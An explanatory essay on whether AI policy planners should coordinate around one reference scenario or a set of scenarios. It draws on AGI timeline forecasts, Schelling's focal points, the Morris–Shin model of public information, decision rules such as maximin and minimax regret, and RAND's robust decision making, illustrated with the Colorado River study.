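# One Reference Scenario or Several: Scenarios for Coordinating AI Policy

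## What reference scenarios and scenario ensembles are

A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold. People plan with scenarios whether or not they believe events will go that way. Armies, bank supervisors, oil companies and climate scientists have used scenarios for decades, and governments and research groups now write them for artificial intelligence (AI). A reference scenario is one that several organisations agree to plan against or compare their results on. A scenario ensemble, or scenario set, is two or more contrasting scenarios meant to be used together.

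Organisations need such agreement because they depend on one another but usually plan separately. Each plan can make sense on its own assumptions and still not fit with the others. Suppose an AI company (a "lab") expects that in 2027 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps on its own, will complete a software project that would take a skilled person a month. A government's cybersecurity agency expects this in 2035. Meanwhile, a standards body is writing a safety test for agents that work for a day at a time, which it will publish in 2029. The lab will need a test two years before one exists, the test will suit agents that the lab has long since replaced, and the agency will not yet have hired anyone who can interpret the results.

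Planners do differ this much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, describes 2024 policy exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it takes to mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The participants' advice varied greatly with the definition of AGI they had in mind and how much warning they thought they had. Foreign policy specialists also disagree about how widely the technology will spread. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026), 46% of respondents expected that only a few actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would. A licensing scheme for five companies would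 suit the first case but miss most developers in the second.

### The terms, with one example

Herman Kahn, a military strategist at RAND, brought the word "scenario" into planning in the 1960s. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) recounts that he meant a more or less imaginative sequence in which "each event forms a context for the other events". By 1972 the oil company Shell had sought him out while developing its own scenario planning.

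Kahn's phrase distinguishes a scenario from a forecast. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability, such as a 60% chance that an agent will complete a month-long software project by the end of 2028. A scenario describes a series of connected events. For example, agents reach that level in 2028, software firms stop hiring beginners, criminals use the same agents to attack hospital networks, and by 2030 insurers refuse to cover hospitals against hacking. A scenario's trajectory is the path that AI capability and its effects follow in it. A hospital manager can ask whether the hospital could cope with this scenario without assigning it a probability.

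The story becomes a baseline when it leaves out any new policy, so that others can measure a policy against it. To estimate the effect of a 2027 law that obliges labs to check who is using their agents, for example, an analyst adds the law to the story, works through the years again, and sees how far hospital break-ins fall. Pielke and Ritchie connect this practice with cost-benefit analysis, which a 1981 US executive order required for federal regulations. They also define a baseline more strongly, as the most likely future if nobody acts to change it. A scenario can meet the first definition but not the second, because a world without new policy is useful for comparison even where everyone expects governments to do something.

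A stress scenario is a severe but plausible scenario for testing whether a plan or an institution would survive. In the example, agents that can do month-long projects arrive early in 2027, and in the same month thieves copy the strongest model and sell it. If the lab, the agency and the standards body agree to plan against the 2028 story, that story is their reference scenario. If they add the theft story and a third, in which agents stall at week-long projects until 2035, and agree to use all three, they have an ensemble.

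### Four choices that are easy to confuse

The question "one scenario or several?" often combines questions that need separate answers. A group of planners has to decide how many scenarios to use, whether everyone will use the same ones, whether to attach probabilities, and whether the scenarios are meant to predict, test or recommend.

People most often confuse the number of scenarios a group uses with whether the group shares them, because they tend to assume that a group with several scenarios has failed to agree. The table separates the two.

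| | Each organisation uses its own | All organisations use the same |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario | The lab plans for month-long agents in 2027 and the agency for 2035. Neither can use the other's results. | All plan against the 2028 story, which is a single reference scenario. |
| Several scenarios | Each draws up a private set. Every plan covers more futures, but the results still do not line up. | All work through the same three stories. The set itself is the shared reference. |

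Climate science has an example of the bottom right-hand cell. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave researchers four emissions scenarios to use in common and declined to name any of them as the best guess. The UK government's published set of AI scenarios could serve planners in the same way. Such a set works as a reference only if its users work through all of it. If the lab reports only on the theft story and the agency only on the stalled one, they are back in the left-hand column, and their plans also look coordinated when they aren't.

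The IPCC's scenario builders argued over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, and the same argument has since come up in AI. Pielke and Ritchie describe both positions and find merit in each. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider held that policy analysts need probabilities to judge how serious a danger is, and will make up their own if they aren't given any. Other scientists answered that nobody can assess the likelihood of a scenario a century ahead, and that a number would give users false confidence. Planning theorists call a situation deep uncertainty when the parties do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them.

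Putting a probability on an AI scenario is awkward, even for 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented a standing panel of AI experts and other forecasters in 2025, gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The panel had actually predicted what share of its members would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to the state of AI. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, changed the wording in its report. This mistake is easy to make. The rapid scenario combined prize-worthy novels, new cancer treatments, research sped up from years to days, and software skill beyond any human engineer. The chance that all of these come true is lower than the chance of any one of them, and both differ from the chance that "rapid" will be the closest of three descriptions.

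The last choice is the scenario's purpose. A predictive scenario describes what its authors expect. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), for example, aims for predictive accuracy and disclaims any recommendation. A prescriptive scenario describes what its authors would like to happen, perhaps a treaty in 2028 and slower development after it. A stress scenario does neither, so dismissing one as improbable misses its purpose. A minister who mistakes a prediction for a proposal may oppose a policy that nobody is recommending.

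### Why AI makes the choice hard

Forecasters disagree about AI timelines by decades. If they broadly agreed, planners could put one reference scenario near the middle of the forecasts and add a stress scenario for safety. Sarma and colleagues compare expert surveys, public forecasting platforms and models that project when enough computing power will be available. Their survey figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. For a newer large survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute questioned the LEAP panel in April and May 2026. The respondents included superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

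Two results from the AI Futures Project, a group that specialises in AI timelines, are at the short end. One is a poll of volunteer forecasters in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The other is the revised expectations that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

| Source of the forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
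| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, on the institute's definition | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, early 2026 | AGI, on the platform's own criteria | About 2033 |
| Computing-power models with updated data | AGI | About 2030 |
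| AI Futures Project, volunteer forecasters | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Part of the spread in forecasts comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition requires a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus needs criteria that somebody can check, so its target is narrower and easier to reach. Lifland and colleagues use another target, the "superhuman AI researcher", which they place roughly at the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI ones.

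Definitions don't explain all the differences between forecasts, however. The same survey gave dates of 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart, for a question about every task and a question about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together, and much of the gap must come from the wording. Sarma and colleagues add that a change of framing can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

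Forecasters also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when its effects show in productivity, jobs or security. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on employment before 2045 could both be right. Among the imagined planners, the cybersecurity agency should therefore watch for a capability's first appearance, while a ministry of labour can wait for signs of its effects.

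The choice of forecasters also has a large effect. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put one milestone at 2047, while the AI Futures Project's volunteers gave 2030 for a similarly worded one, although the volunteers had to consider only cognitive tasks. Volunteers in a forecasting exercise run by a group known for short timelines are unlikely to be a fair sample of AI researchers.

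All of these dates have moved, mostly earlier. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates again after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI lab, was making progress at about twice its historical rate. A reference scenario tied to one group's median date could be out of date within three months.

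Short-run records give planners limited help in deciding whose forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that both groups had predicted the year's progress about equally well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over the 18 months up to October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are a good reason to distrust a scenario of comfortably slow progress over the next year or two. They are weaker evidence on whether a given effect will arrive in 2030 or 2050, because people who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about what those scores will lead to.

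Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. More data will therefore not quickly lead every party to accept the same trajectory as the likely one, and the review advises planners to use forecasts to build scenarios. Planners can still agree to use a single scenario, but they would be choosing it for convenience, and most of the disagreement would remain.

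### Usability and blind spots

Usability and blind spots are two standards for judging any such choice. Usability is how easily busy people can apply a scenario, explain it to others and compare the results they get with it. A blind spot is a future that matters to the decision but that the scenario or set leaves out. In the example, a standards body with six staff could test one draft against the 2028 story in a month and show the result to the lab and the agency in a single page. It would learn nothing about what happens after a theft. Using all three stories would cover the theft, but it would take about three times the work, and the body would have to explain any draft that passed two tests and failed one. The ensemble would still have a blind spot, because none of the three stories covers a world in which dozens of countries build such agents.

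Coordination theory and decision theory can show which arrangement does better under stated assumptions, and experiments can show how scenarios change individuals' judgement in a controlled setting. The records of climate science, bank supervision and defence planning show what institutions did with scenarios over many years, but without a comparison group. The AI scenarios and rules in use by late 2026 mainly show which futures planners already assume.

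## Coordination theory: what a shared scenario gains and what it costs

A shared scenario can be useful even when it turns out to be wrong, because plans that rest on the same assumptions fit together. Suppose the lab, the cybersecurity agency and the standards body all plan for month-long agents in 2028, and the agents arrive in 2030. All three will have spent money two years early, but the test will suit the agents and the agency will have staff who can interpret the results. The danger is that everyone who plans around the scenario repeats its mistakes. Economists have studied how people settle on a common plan, and when the harm from a shared mistake outweighs the benefit of coordinating.

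### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how people coordinate when they cannot talk. He asked an informal sample of people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they could not communicate and the other person had the same instructions. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station has no special merit as a meeting place, but people chose it because they expected the other person to choose it. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

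A published scenario can work in the same way. Suppose the standards body privately expects month-long agents in 2031 and the lab expects them in 2027. If each expects the other to use the published scenario, which has such agents arriving in 2028, each does best to use it in their joint work, even though neither thinks 2028 is the most likely year. In Schelling's example, a bystander steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. The bystander has "only the power of suggestion", but drivers follow because any common direction is better than none, even for those who wait longest.

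A focal point usually has to be unique. On one of Schelling's maps, which had a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met. The four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. Planners would have the same difficulty coordinating if five institutes each published a reference scenario of equal standing. So would users of a scenario ensemble if they could each pick the member they liked.

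Focal points can also favour one side. In another of Schelling's games, player A won $3 and player B won $2 if both wrote "heads". If both wrote "tails", A won $2 and B won $3, and if their answers differed, neither won anything. Of 22 people in B's position, 15 wrote "heads", accepting the smaller prize. Whoever writes a reference scenario therefore has some power over the other parties. A 2028 date may suit a lab that has already built its safety tools but burden an agency whose budget is fixed until 2029. The agency may still go along because planning alone would be worse.

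Governments and labs can talk to each other, so Schelling's games in which players cannot communicate are an imperfect comparison. Schelling argued that focal points still matter when negotiators face a deadline, although a laboratory test summarised by the American Economic Association gave mixed results. Talking also helps less when hundreds of organisations need compatible plans, because they cannot all negotiate with one another.

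### A model with a right answer

In the Grand Central Station example, any meeting place was correct if both people chose it. AI planners can all agree and still be wrong, because month-long agents will arrive in a particular year whatever anyone plans. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models actors who each want both to be right and to match the others. Morris and Shin had central banks and financial markets in mind, but the model also fits organisations that read a common scenario.

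Let θ be the unknown year in which agents first complete month-long projects. There are very many planners, and each planner i chooses a year to plan for, a_i. The planner's payoff is

u_i = −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(L_i − L̄)

The first term penalizes a planner for being far from the truth. L_i is the average squared distance between this planner's choice and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L_i over all planners. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching the others. Because the payoff subtracts L̄, the matching terms add up to zero across the group. One planner can therefore gain from matching only at the expense of others, and the group's welfare depends only on how close the choices are to θ.

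To get the best payoff, a planner mixes an estimate of the truth with an estimate of the average plan, ā:

a_i = (1 − r) × E_i(θ) + r × E_i(ā)

E_i means planner i's expectation. Each planner has a private signal x_i, such as the organisation's own forecast, and a public signal y, the shared scenario, which everyone sees. Each signal equals θ plus a random error that is zero on average, and all the errors are independent. Private signals have precision β and the scenario has precision α, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. A forecast with a typical error (standard deviation) of one year has a precision of 1, and one with a typical error of two years has ¼.

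A planner who cared only about the truth would weight the two signals by their precision, which gives (αy + βx_i)/(α + β). To match the others, the planner must also guess what they will do. Suppose they all put a weight k on their private signals and 1 − k on the scenario. Their private errors cancel out in a large group, so the average plan is kθ + (1 − k)y. Substituting this into the rule for the best plan shows that planner i should put a weight of β(rk + 1 − r)/(α + β) on the private signal. Everyone is in the same position, so in equilibrium this weight must itself equal k. Solving for k gives

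a_i = [αy + β(1 − r)x_i] / [α + β(1 − r)]

The scenario's weight is therefore α/[α + β(1 − r)], which is more than its precision justifies whenever r is above zero. If the scenario and the private forecasts are equally precise and r is ¾, planners give the scenario a weight of 80%, although accuracy alone would justify 50%. They do this because each planner knows that all the others have seen the scenario, which makes it a better guide to the others' plans than a private forecast.

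### When a more precise scenario does harm

The group's welfare is minus the average squared error of the plans. In the equilibrium, each plan misses θ by a weighted mix of the scenario's error and the planner's own. Squaring that mix and taking the average gives expected welfare:

E(W) = −[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

The effect of a small improvement in the scenario has the same sign as α − (2r − 1)(1 − r)β. If r is ½ or less, this is always positive and a better scenario always helps. If r is above ½, a more precise scenario lowers welfare when

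β/α > 1 / [(2r − 1)(1 − r)]

The product (2r − 1)(1 − r) is largest at r = ¾, where it is ½ × ¼ = ⅛. The threshold is therefore lowest there, at 8. It is 10⅔ at r = ⅝ and r = ⅞, and it rises without limit as r approaches ½ or 1. Even in the worst case, private forecasts must be more than eight times as precise as the scenario before improving the scenario does harm. This means the scenario's typical error must be more than about 2.8 times that of the private forecasts.

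The table applies the formulas to planners whose private forecasts have a typical error of one year, with r at ¾.

| Typical error of the scenario | Weight planners give it | Weight its accuracy justifies | Average squared error of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2.8 years | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 1.4 years | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |
| 6 months | 94% | 80% | 0.22 |

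Publishing the 2.8-year scenario makes plans a third worse than publishing nothing, because planners neglect their own better forecasts in favour of it. Making the scenario more accurate improves the plans, but it has to be accurate to within about 1.4 years before planners do better with it than without it. Morris and Shin concluded that a publisher who can improve accuracy only up to some limit does best to publish either nothing or the most accurate signal possible.

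### How likely is the harmful case?

In a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) accepted the model but argued that it favours publication. More precise public information can do harm only if actors care more about matching others than about being right and the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as a private one. Svensson thought this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on economic data than any private firm does. He also showed that publishing is better than not publishing whenever α is greater than β(2r − 1). Since r is below 1, this always holds when the public signal is as precise as the private ones. He added that some public information always exists, so the "no scenario" row is hypothetical.

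Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, but pointed out that when r is close to 1, a scenario must be quite precise relative to private forecasts to be worth publishing. At r = 0.95, for example, it needs at least 90% of the private forecasts' precision. They concluded that whether to publish depends on the facts of each case. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, then added a central bank that acts on the economy directly as well as making announcements, and found that this strengthens the original warning considerably. The result matters for governments, which can fund a testing centre themselves as well as publish a scenario that encourages others to build one.

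Svensson's argument depends on the publisher knowing at least roughly as much as its readers, which is plausible for most users of an AI scenario. A standards body with six staff probably has no forecasters of its own, and in Morris and Shin's model a more precise public signal always helps people who have no private information. Labs are a harder case because they see results from their own models before outsiders do, and their leaders' forecasts were only slightly off in Todd's scoring. A lab that set aside its own evidence in favour of a government scenario could be making a serious mistake. However, AI forecasts are so uncertain that few labs could be confident of being 2.8 times as accurate as a careful public scenario, at least for dates several years away.

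### When matching has real value

The harmful case also depends on L̄, the term that makes matching a contest with no overall gain. In *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* (2005), Angeletos and Pavan compare how much people want to coordinate with how much coordination is worth to the group. In Morris and Shin's model, people want to coordinate with strength r, but coordination is worth nothing to the group, so people rely too much on the public signal. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (2007), Angeletos and Pavan conclude that if accurate information would remove every other inefficiency, public information can reduce welfare only when people want to coordinate more than is good for the group.

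The opposite can also happen. Angeletos and Pavan, in *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities*, studied investors whose returns rise as others invest more. As long as this effect is fairly weak, more precise public information always raises welfare. More precise private information can lower it, because investors find it harder to predict one another. Angeletos and Pavan expect similar results with network externalities, where a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it.

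Compatible technical standards are an example of a network externality. Suppose a lab records its agents' actions in a certain log format, a standards body writes a test that reads this format, and the agency trains its investigators to use it. If the lab uses a different format, the agency cannot read the logs after a break-in, and nobody gains from the mismatch. The payoff for such plans should leave out L̄:

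u_i = −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r × L_i

Planners behave exactly as before, because no single planner can change L̄, but the total loss now includes the mismatch between plans. With the same one-year private errors and r at ¾, the total loss is 1.75 without a scenario, 1.00 with the 2.8-year scenario, and 0.23 with a one-year scenario. The 2.8-year scenario, which made plans a third less accurate, now cuts the total loss by more than 40%. In this version, a more precise scenario lowers the total loss at every value of r. Planners give the one-year scenario a weight of 80%, but about 88% would be best for the group. They rely on it too little because each one ignores how much its own conformity helps the others.

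The case for one reference scenario is therefore strongest where organisations' plans have to be compatible, as with log formats, test procedures, the definitions in incident reports and the year when a new test replaces an old one. It is weaker where organisations match each other mainly to avoid looking different. Two research funders that expect different futures, and so back different safety methods, may do more good than two that back the same method.

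People can also coordinate on the wrong outcome when the benefit of joining depends on enough others joining. In a second model, Angeletos and Pavan give each investor a return of θ, plus 1 if at least half of all investors take part, at a cost of 1. Suppose the investors are labs deciding whether to adopt a log format, and θ is 0.4. Each lab that adopts it gains 0.4 if at least half do and loses 0.6 if fewer do. If every lab knows this, universal adoption and universal refusal are both stable, since no lab wants to be the exception. A well-known scenario in which the format fails could then lead every lab to refuse, although all would be better off if they all adopted it. More precise public information makes it more likely that both outcomes are possible, so if labs tend to end up refusing, somewhat vaguer public information is better.

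### Where a scenario differs from a public signal

These models assume that the public signal is an honest estimate whose errors average zero, and that everyone knows how precise it is. But a scenario may lean one way, perhaps because its writers want funding for their cause or deliberately chose an early date for a stress scenario. Planners who treat it as an estimate will absorb part of the lean, and they will absorb more if they want to match each other. With equally precise public and private signals and r at ¾, a lean of two years shifts everyone's plan by 1.6 years, compared with one year if planners weighted the signals by accuracy alone.

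A scenario can also repeat a mistake that its readers already share. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a flawed conventional wisdom has affected everyone's private signals. The central bank has two estimates, one affected by the same conventional wisdom and one independent of it. If the two are equally noisy, combining them halves the variance of the error in what the bank publishes. With r at ½, however, the average squared error of people's decisions is 0.39 when the bank publishes the combined estimate and 0.35 when it publishes the independent one alone. The independent estimate leads to better decisions, despite being less accurate, because its errors differ from those everyone already makes. Svensson objected that a bank could average many private estimates, which would reduce its exposure to the shared error. In that case the combined estimate is better, with an average squared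 error of 0.20. An AI scenario that draws on the same expert surveys its readers have already seen risks repeating their shared errors, as in the first case. A less accurate scenario from people outside that circle could serve planners better.

Publishing a scenario can also change the future it describes. In Morris and Shin's model, θ is the same whatever people do, but the arrival of month-long agents depends partly on what labs and governments decide. Labs that read the 2028 story might spend more to be first, and the agents might then arrive in 2027. A government alarmed by the same story might restrict training and delay them until 2030. Either way, comparing the scenario with what happened would not show whether it was a good forecast when it was written.

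The same problem affects the information that scenario writers need for their next edition. Morris and colleagues warn that the more a central bank has shaped the beliefs of the markets it looks to for guidance, the more it sees "merely its own reflection". If a government publishes the 2028 story and then surveys organisations about their plans, many will answer 2028 because they adopted that story. Organisations that rely on the shared forecast also have less reason to pay for their own, as Morris and Shin note. Planners can limit both problems by recording the year they expect separately from the year they have agreed to plan for. A gap between the two would also suggest that the reference scenario needs revising.

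The models represent the future as a single number, which limits their use for studying sets of scenarios. In them, two independent published estimates of θ are equivalent to one estimate whose precision is the sum of theirs, so a set of scenarios helps only by making the average more accurate. The theft story is a stress scenario, and averaging it with the 2028 story would defeat its purpose.

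## Decision theory: choosing a policy against one future or several

Decision theorists keep scenarios separate instead of averaging them. They list the policies, estimate how each would turn out in each scenario, and apply a rule to choose a policy. Four rules are common, and they can lead to different choices from the same estimates.

### Four rules applied to one example

Suppose a government has to decide how much capacity to build for testing AI agents and considers three scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, agents stall at week-long projects until 2035. In the continued-progress scenario, agents complete month-long projects in 2028 and keep improving at about the same rate. In the take-off scenario, AI systems take over most AI research, and capability rises as much in a few months as it used to in several years.

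The government has four options. It can wait and build nothing until it sees a need. It can follow a continued-progress plan and open a testing centre in 2028 for AI agents that can do month-long tasks. It can follow a take-off plan and build a large, heavily guarded centre immediately. Finally, it can follow a staged plan, in which it opens a small centre now, signs contracts for a larger one, and expands if an agreed trigger occurs. A trigger is an observable event, such as labs reporting that AI does most of their research. The scores below are invented. A positive score means that the benefits exceed the costs, and −20 means severe harm that the government could have prevented.

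| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | −20 | −2.0 | −20 | 28 |
| Continued-progress plan | 6 | 10 | −5 | 3.7 | −5 | 13 |
| Take-off plan | −4 | 3 | 8 | 2.3 | −4 | 14 |
| Staged plan | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5.7 | 4 | 4 |

The simplest rule is to choose the policy that does best in the reference scenario. If that scenario is continued progress, the continued-progress plan scores highest, with 10. If it is slow progress, waiting scores highest, and if it is take-off, the take-off plan does. The staged plan does not score highest in any scenario, so a government that looked at only one scenario would never choose it.

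Under the expected-value rule, the government multiplies each plan's score in a scenario by the probability of that scenario, adds up the results for each plan, and picks the plan with the highest total. If nobody can agree on probabilities, it can give every scenario equal weight, as in the "Average" column. The staged plan then scores highest with 5.7, compared with 3.7 for the continued-progress plan.

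Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, selects the policy with the best worst case. Here it selects the staged plan, which never scores below 4, while every other policy has a negative score in at least one future.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, a rule that selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between a policy's result in a scenario and the best result available there. In the take-off scenario the best score is 8, so the continued-progress plan, with −5, has a regret of 13. The staged plan has regrets of 4, 3 and 4, so this rule also selects it.

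Three of the four rules pick the staged plan. Without it, the continued-progress plan has the highest average and a slightly smaller maximum regret than the take-off plan (13 against 14), but maximin selects the take-off plan because its worst score is −4 rather than −5. Maximin depends only on each plan's worst score, so one extreme scenario can decide the choice however unlikely it is. Adding a policy to the list can change the regret results, because it can raise the best available score in a scenario. Expected value needs probabilities, which the parties may not be able to agree on.

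### How likely take-off has to be

The government can still learn something useful about probabilities without agreeing on them. Let s, c and t be the probabilities of slow progress, continued progress and take-off. The expected values are

continued-progress plan: 6s + 10c − 5t

staged plan: 6s + 7c + 4t

The continued-progress plan's value minus the staged plan's is 3c − 9t, because the staged plan scores 3 points lower if progress continues and 9 points higher if there is a take-off. The probability of slow progress drops out because both plans score 6 in that case. The continued-progress plan is therefore better only if continued progress is more than three times as probable as take-off (c > 3t).

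Some disagreements about probabilities don't change which plan to choose. If two advisers both put continued progress at 50%, and one puts take-off at 20% and the other at 40%, they should both prefer the staged plan to the continued-progress plan. An adviser who puts take-off at 10% should prefer the continued-progress plan. The advisers need to agree only on whether the probability of take-off is above the threshold, which is about 17% in this case.

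The threshold comes from comparing only two of the policies. If take-off were impossible, for example, waiting would beat the continued-progress plan once the probability of slow progress passed 60%.

The staged plan also depends on the trigger working. Suppose the government notices the take-off in time with probability q, and otherwise ends up with −5, as it would under the continued-progress plan. At probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, the staged plan is better only if q is above two-thirds. A take-off that unfolds inside a lab over a few months may be hard for a government to notice, so the case for staging depends partly on whether labs have to report what they see.

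### What a shared reference has to be worth

The example so far has one government acting alone, which leaves out the benefit of coordination. Suppose that if every organisation plans against the continued-progress scenario, their plans fit together better and the continued-progress plan gains k points in every scenario. At probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, the continued-progress plan has an expected value of 5.25 + k, compared with 6 for the staged plan. Planning against the shared scenario is therefore better only if k is more than 0.75. In general, k has to exceed 9t − 3c.

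How large k has to be depends heavily on the decision rule:

| Rule | Gain needed for the continued-progress plan to win |
|---|---|
| Best in the reference scenario | None |
| Expected value at 25%, 50% and 25% | More than 0.75 |
| Expected value with equal weights | More than 2 |
| Minimax regret | More than 5 |
| Maximin | More than 9 |

A planner who weighs probabilities may accept a single reference scenario for a modest gain in compatibility, but one who mainly wants to avoid disaster will need a gain about as large as the best score in the original table.

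Plans may also fit together better only if progress does continue. In that case k has to exceed 1.5, because the government gets the gain only half the time. Organisations could also coordinate on the staged plan by using the same triggers and contracts. If they gained from that too, only the difference between the two gains would favour the single reference. For log formats, this difference may be close to zero, since all three scenarios can share a format. For the opening date of a test centre, it could be larger, because a single date is easier to plan around than one that depends on a trigger.

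### When the number of scenarios does not matter

Sometimes one policy is best in every scenario. Suppose the government could keep an up-to-date list of whom to call at each lab in an emergency, and that keeping the list scores 1, 2 and 5 in the three scenarios, while having no list scores 0 in each. Keeping the list then has the highest expected value whatever the scenarios' probabilities, the best worst case and no regret. Planning with any one of the scenarios leads to the same decision as planning with all three.

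Costa Rica's plan to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050 comes close to this. In *The Benefits and Costs of Decarbonizing Costa Rica's Economy*, Groves, Syme and colleagues (2020) found a net benefit of $41 billion between 2020 and 2050 under standard assumptions, then repeated the calculation for thousands of other futures. According to RAND's *Costa Rica Leads the Way in Cutting Carbon Emissions*, the plan's costs exceeded its benefits in only 21 of 3,003 futures, or 0.7%. A minister who had seen only the standard case would have made the same decision about whether to go ahead.

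This result has two limits. The minister could not have known that the standard case was enough until somebody had tried the others. The result also shows only that the plan beat having no plan, and the best way to carry it out can differ between futures. Groves and colleagues therefore went on to look for conditions that would make the plan miss its goals.

### Robust decision making

Few decisions are as clear as this, and real planners face far more than three futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steve Bankes and David Groves at RAND developed robust decision making (RDM) for such cases. It grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about combat simulations whose predictions nobody could trust. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes RDM's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Traditional analysts first get people to agree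 on assumptions about the future and then work out the best policy, whereas analysts using RDM start with a policy and look for the futures in which it would fail. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (Lempert, Groves and colleagues, 2006) presents RDM as a repeating process, which today usually has five steps.

1. **Frame the decision.** The parties list their goals, the actions they could take, the uncertainties they cannot control, and the models that connect actions to results.
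2. **Run the policies through many futures.** Analysts vary the uncertain inputs together and simulate each policy in each combination, often thousands of times.
3. **Find where each policy fails.** A computer searches the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes. Analysts call this scenario discovery.
4. **Compare the trade-offs.** The parties see what protection against each kind of failure would cost, and how likely that failure would have to be to justify the cost.
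5. **Improve the policies and repeat.** Analysts add precautions or triggers, and test the new versions against further futures, including ones chosen to break them.

Scenario discovery reverses the usual order of writing scenarios first and then testing policies against them. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applies it to water management in California, using statistical analysis of many model runs to find the scenarios that matter most.

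Suppose analysts simulate the continued-progress plan in 1,000 futures, varying when month-long agents arrive, how much agents speed up AI research, and how long the government takes to hire testers. The plan fails in 200 of them. A common algorithm, the patient rule induction method (PRIM), starts with all 1,000 futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice off the range of one input, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining futures. It might end with the futures in which agents speed up research more than fivefold and hiring takes longer than 18 months. Suppose 180 futures meet both conditions and the plan fails in 150 of them. The share of these futures that are failures, called density, is 83% (150 of 180), and the share of all failures that meet the conditions, called coverage, is 75% (150 of 200). Trimming further usually raises density and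 lowers coverage.

The two conditions, fast research and slow hiring, form a short scenario. It does not include the arrival date of month-long agents, so the planners could stop arguing about that date, at least for this decision.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people, and a 1922 agreement divides its water among seven US states. In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's largest dams, began a study of whether the river could meet demand until 2060. They used RDM to find out when the system would fail and what could be done about it.

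The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for water demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate, giving 23,508 futures. One goal was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Using scenario discovery, they found that the states on the lower river were at risk if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Both conditions appear in the historical record.

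The study then tested four packages of measures as staged plans. Each year, a simulated manager looked at the levels of the two main reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set thresholds, the manager carried out the next measure on the list. In futures with declining flow, the two most protective packages had the fewest years of critically low water in Lake Mead and cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package that favoured environmental measures cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year and protected the lake less well. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) lists urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination among the options that consistently worked.

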